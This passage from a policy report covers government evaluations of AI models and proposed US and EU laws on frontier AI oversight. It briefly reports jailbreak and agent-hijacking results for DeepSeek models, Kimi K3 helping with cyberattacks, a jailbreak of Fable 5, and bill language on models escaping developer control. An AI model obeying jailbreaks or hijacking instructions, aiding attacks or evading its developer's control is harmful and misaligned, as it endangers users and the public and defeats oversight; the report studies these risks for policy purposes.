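NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

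In May 2026 the center published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. Private tests are a useful check on a developer's claims because the developer cannot train its model on questions it has never seen.

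The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the center probably has a political agenda, noting that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models while the center's data show a widening one. Lutnick's comments make that suspicion reasonable. But the center also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which is good publicity for DeepSeek.

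The evaluations do not show whether DeepSeek improved its security. The center's May evaluation of V4 covered only abilities and cost, and did not repeat the earlier jailbreak and hijacking tests. The censorship results are also hard to compare over time, because the center used a larger set of questions in December 2025 than in September (CAISI, 2025).

Other Chinese developers continued to release models with weak safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objecting when the American and British institutes tested it in July 2026. DeepSeek's security had by then received ten months of publicity, but this evidently had not persuaded Moonshot AI to block such requests.

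Publicity is more likely to work through customers. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts could use the hijacking results to rule out a model, which would give the developer a commercial reason to fix it. Many other customers may care more about price. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the center's first evaluation.

### Canada, Singapore and France

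There is not enough evidence to credit the Canadian, Singaporean or French body with a change by any developer.

Canada has the nearest case to a developer changing its practices because of an institute. After OpenAI's chief executive spoke to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, in March 2026, the company promised stricter rules on contacting the police. The Canadian institute had not yet examined OpenAI's protocols, so the minister's threats and public anger over the Tumbler Ridge shooting explain the promise better than the institute's work does. The institute's report could still lead to further changes, especially if Solomon publishes it.

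The Singapore institute's joint studies mostly compare testing methods, so a developer will find less to fix in them than in a report on a single product. A company may have corrected a fault after Singapore's earlier red-teaming of a frontier model, but that is a guess based on the kind of work it was.

In France, LNE probably has some influence over companies that pay it for certification, since they have to meet its criteria. But LNE was certifying companies before INESIA existed, and those companies chose to apply.

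## Changing a body's authority by law

A legislature that wants more from an AI safety institute can write its advisory role into law, let it license outside auditors, or give the government power to inspect and stop models. Members of the US Congress have drafted bills for all three, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The EU, whose regulator already has binding power, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office more to supervise.

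### Writing the advisory role into law

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would require NIST to establish the center within 90 days. The center would help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI, using information that is public or that companies choose to provide. The bill gives the center's director no new enforcement authority and puts no new duties on developers.

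Even so, it would change the center's work. It would bring back research on labeling and authenticating AI-generated content, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped from the mission in 2025. It would also allow only the center and the company to see material that the company marks as confidential. Under a strict reading, this would exclude the experts from other agencies who now take part in the center's tests, unless the company agreed not to mark the material.

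The House Science Committee's bill, H.R. 9363, is closer to what the center does now. A revised text from 22 June, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), directs the center to offer developers voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests. It states that the center's director gets no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It authorizes $20 million a year, twice what Congress has been giving the center, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped some lawmakers from authorizing more.

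H.R. 9363 might have helped the center in June 2026, when officials paid little attention to its tests of Anthropic's Fable 5. Under the bill, the White House would have to include the director in any interagency discussion of AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could also decide whether to publish the center's evaluations. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill doesn't protect the director from dismissal, so an administration that disliked a report could still find a way to stop it.

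No federal, state or local government could regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer had given the center. For example, if a company handed over its own tests showing that a model could help design a weapon, regulators could not rely on those documents. The text is less clear about results from the center's own tests of a model the company supplied.

The bill also allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another agency in the Commerce Department or to a new agency of its own. The study would recommend any changes to the center's authority and funding. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Moving the center would not by itself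 require developers to cooperate with it.

The committee took up H.R. 9363 in the last week of June. A separate House bill, Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would also put the center into law, with $10 million for its first year. It states that companies do not have to share data with the center.

### Licensing outside auditors

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would place the center in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, authorize $100 million a year for three years, and have the center license private auditors.

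The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million would have to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- hire a licensed auditor to review its compliance and safeguards every six months;
- give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems;
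- report to the center within 30 days of each audit on the findings and its response.

Developers with revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the center about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The center could revoke an auditor's license, call for an extra audit or refer a developer to the attorney general, who could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The center could not order a developer to change a model, and Transformer notes that developers would not have to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

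Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the draft, largely because its override of state laws put off most Democrats. They turned its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

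The new bill makes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security responsible for licensing auditors, now called verifiers, and does not mention the center. It also divides developers into three groups, each of which has the duties of the groups above it in the table as well as its own. The revenue and spending figures in the table are totals over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Which companies it covers | Main duties |
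|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register with the government |
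| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months; give it access; answer its recommendations within 14 days |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because they would have to compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of a disaster.

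Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, considers this flexibility a strength. Verifiers could compete and improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law, and the government could revoke the license of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

Verifiers might also compete by being lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are. But it protects verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, so the threat of losing a license would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

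### Power to compel tests and block models

A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make government testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program before release. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or face daily fines. The EU has no such requirement before release. The US center would remain advisory, because the bill would give the new powers to the Energy Department.

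The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", though it would not require approval before release. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an act such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

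The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The secretary could then issue a 90-day final order and renew it based on new findings. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

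These orders could cover a model that a company uses only internally, which neither the center's agreements nor the White House's testing framework reliably covers. However, the danger would have to be imminent, even if a verifier had found the model's safeguards inadequate. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk without showing that disaster is imminent.

Anthropic has proposed a different procedure. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026 on a draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft has a similar threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal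 judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would require developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the department. Independent evaluators would assess developers regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

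Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove its case in court before a model goes offline, while under the House bill the developer must comply first and can sue afterward. Anthropic's version need not be slow, since a judge can act within hours in an emergency, but officials would need to have their evidence ready.

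Both texts respond to the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to convince a judge, and judging by the public evidence about the jailbreak, it would probably have failed. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in this requirement, though it would protect Anthropic's rivals equally.

The FRONTIER Act would have helped Anthropic less. It makes emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same reason to argue that this limit did not apply. Developers also could not normally challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary made it final. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so an order of that length could end before a court reviewed it.

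Anthropic's draft bill had not been introduced in Congress when Politico published it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another draft on catastrophic risks, from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Thune, the Republican majority leader, has a large say in which bills the Senate votes on, so that draft may matter more than its late start suggests.

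### What the Digital Omnibus changed in the EU

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, in November 2025. The EU adopted the part on AI in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, just before the original rules on high-risk systems would have begun to apply. The process took about eight months, so a legislature can amend an AI law fairly quickly when it has to meet a deadline.

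The Omnibus kept the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising products that run on a model developed by the same company and products that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. Christoph, writing in May before the final text was settled, describes the office's supervision of these products as exclusive. The Commission's proposal made an exception for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

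If OpenAI sold a tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model inside it. A developer that sells its own products benefits from dealing with one regulator instead of up to 27, but that regulator can inspect the developer's premises when investigating a product, which it cannot do when investigating a model.

The new work will strain the office. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended that the office have at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is more than double the number in its safety and compliance units in July 2026. The delay of most rules on high-risk systems gives the Commission some time to hire.

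### Arguments over stronger powers

Developers might welcome a law that restricts them if it also constrains how the government can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to give reasons for an order and state the conditions for ending it, which the June export order did not do. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The procedure would be fairer, but developers could not always predict the outcome because terms such as "imminent" would still be open to dispute.

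Protection from political swings is a weaker argument for these bills. The commerce secretary, who issued the June export order, would still choose the center's director under H.R. 9363, and the FRONTIER Act would give the secretary the power to suspend models. The center's legal basis would also expire after five years under H.R. 9363 and after three under the Great American AI Act draft, so companies and administrations that disliked the center could lobby against renewal.

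Stronger powers could also lead developers to tell the center only what the law required. Congress could reduce this risk by passing H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act together. The center would then stay an adviser inside NIST, while the under secretary handled licensing and the secretary issued orders. However, H.R. 9363's ban on using developers' information for regulation could keep the center's best evidence from the officials who needed it.

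The burden on companies would depend heavily on their size. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top group would earn about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take more than a fifth of its revenue. For a developer earning $40 billion a year, the same fine would take less than 1%. Such a company might pay the fine instead of complying, although a court could also order it to comply. Small developers would mainly have to write reports. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so some dangerous models could fall outside the law as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

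The draft Great American AI Act has drawn the most opposition for overriding state laws. It would stop states from enforcing any law aimed specifically at how developers build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this would displace a California law on disclosing training data and replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress had already rejected broader limits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add limits to a defense bill also failed.

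Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes opponents including the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The latter's president said states had acted as a "backstop" while Congress stalled.

The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower, covering only disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft covers much the same subjects, though The Next Web reported in October that the company planned to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. An override of this kind is easier to defend because federal duties would replace the state duties it removes. But the House bill's override has no end date, and the under secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers'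 frameworks. If those requirements were weak, California could not impose stricter ones.
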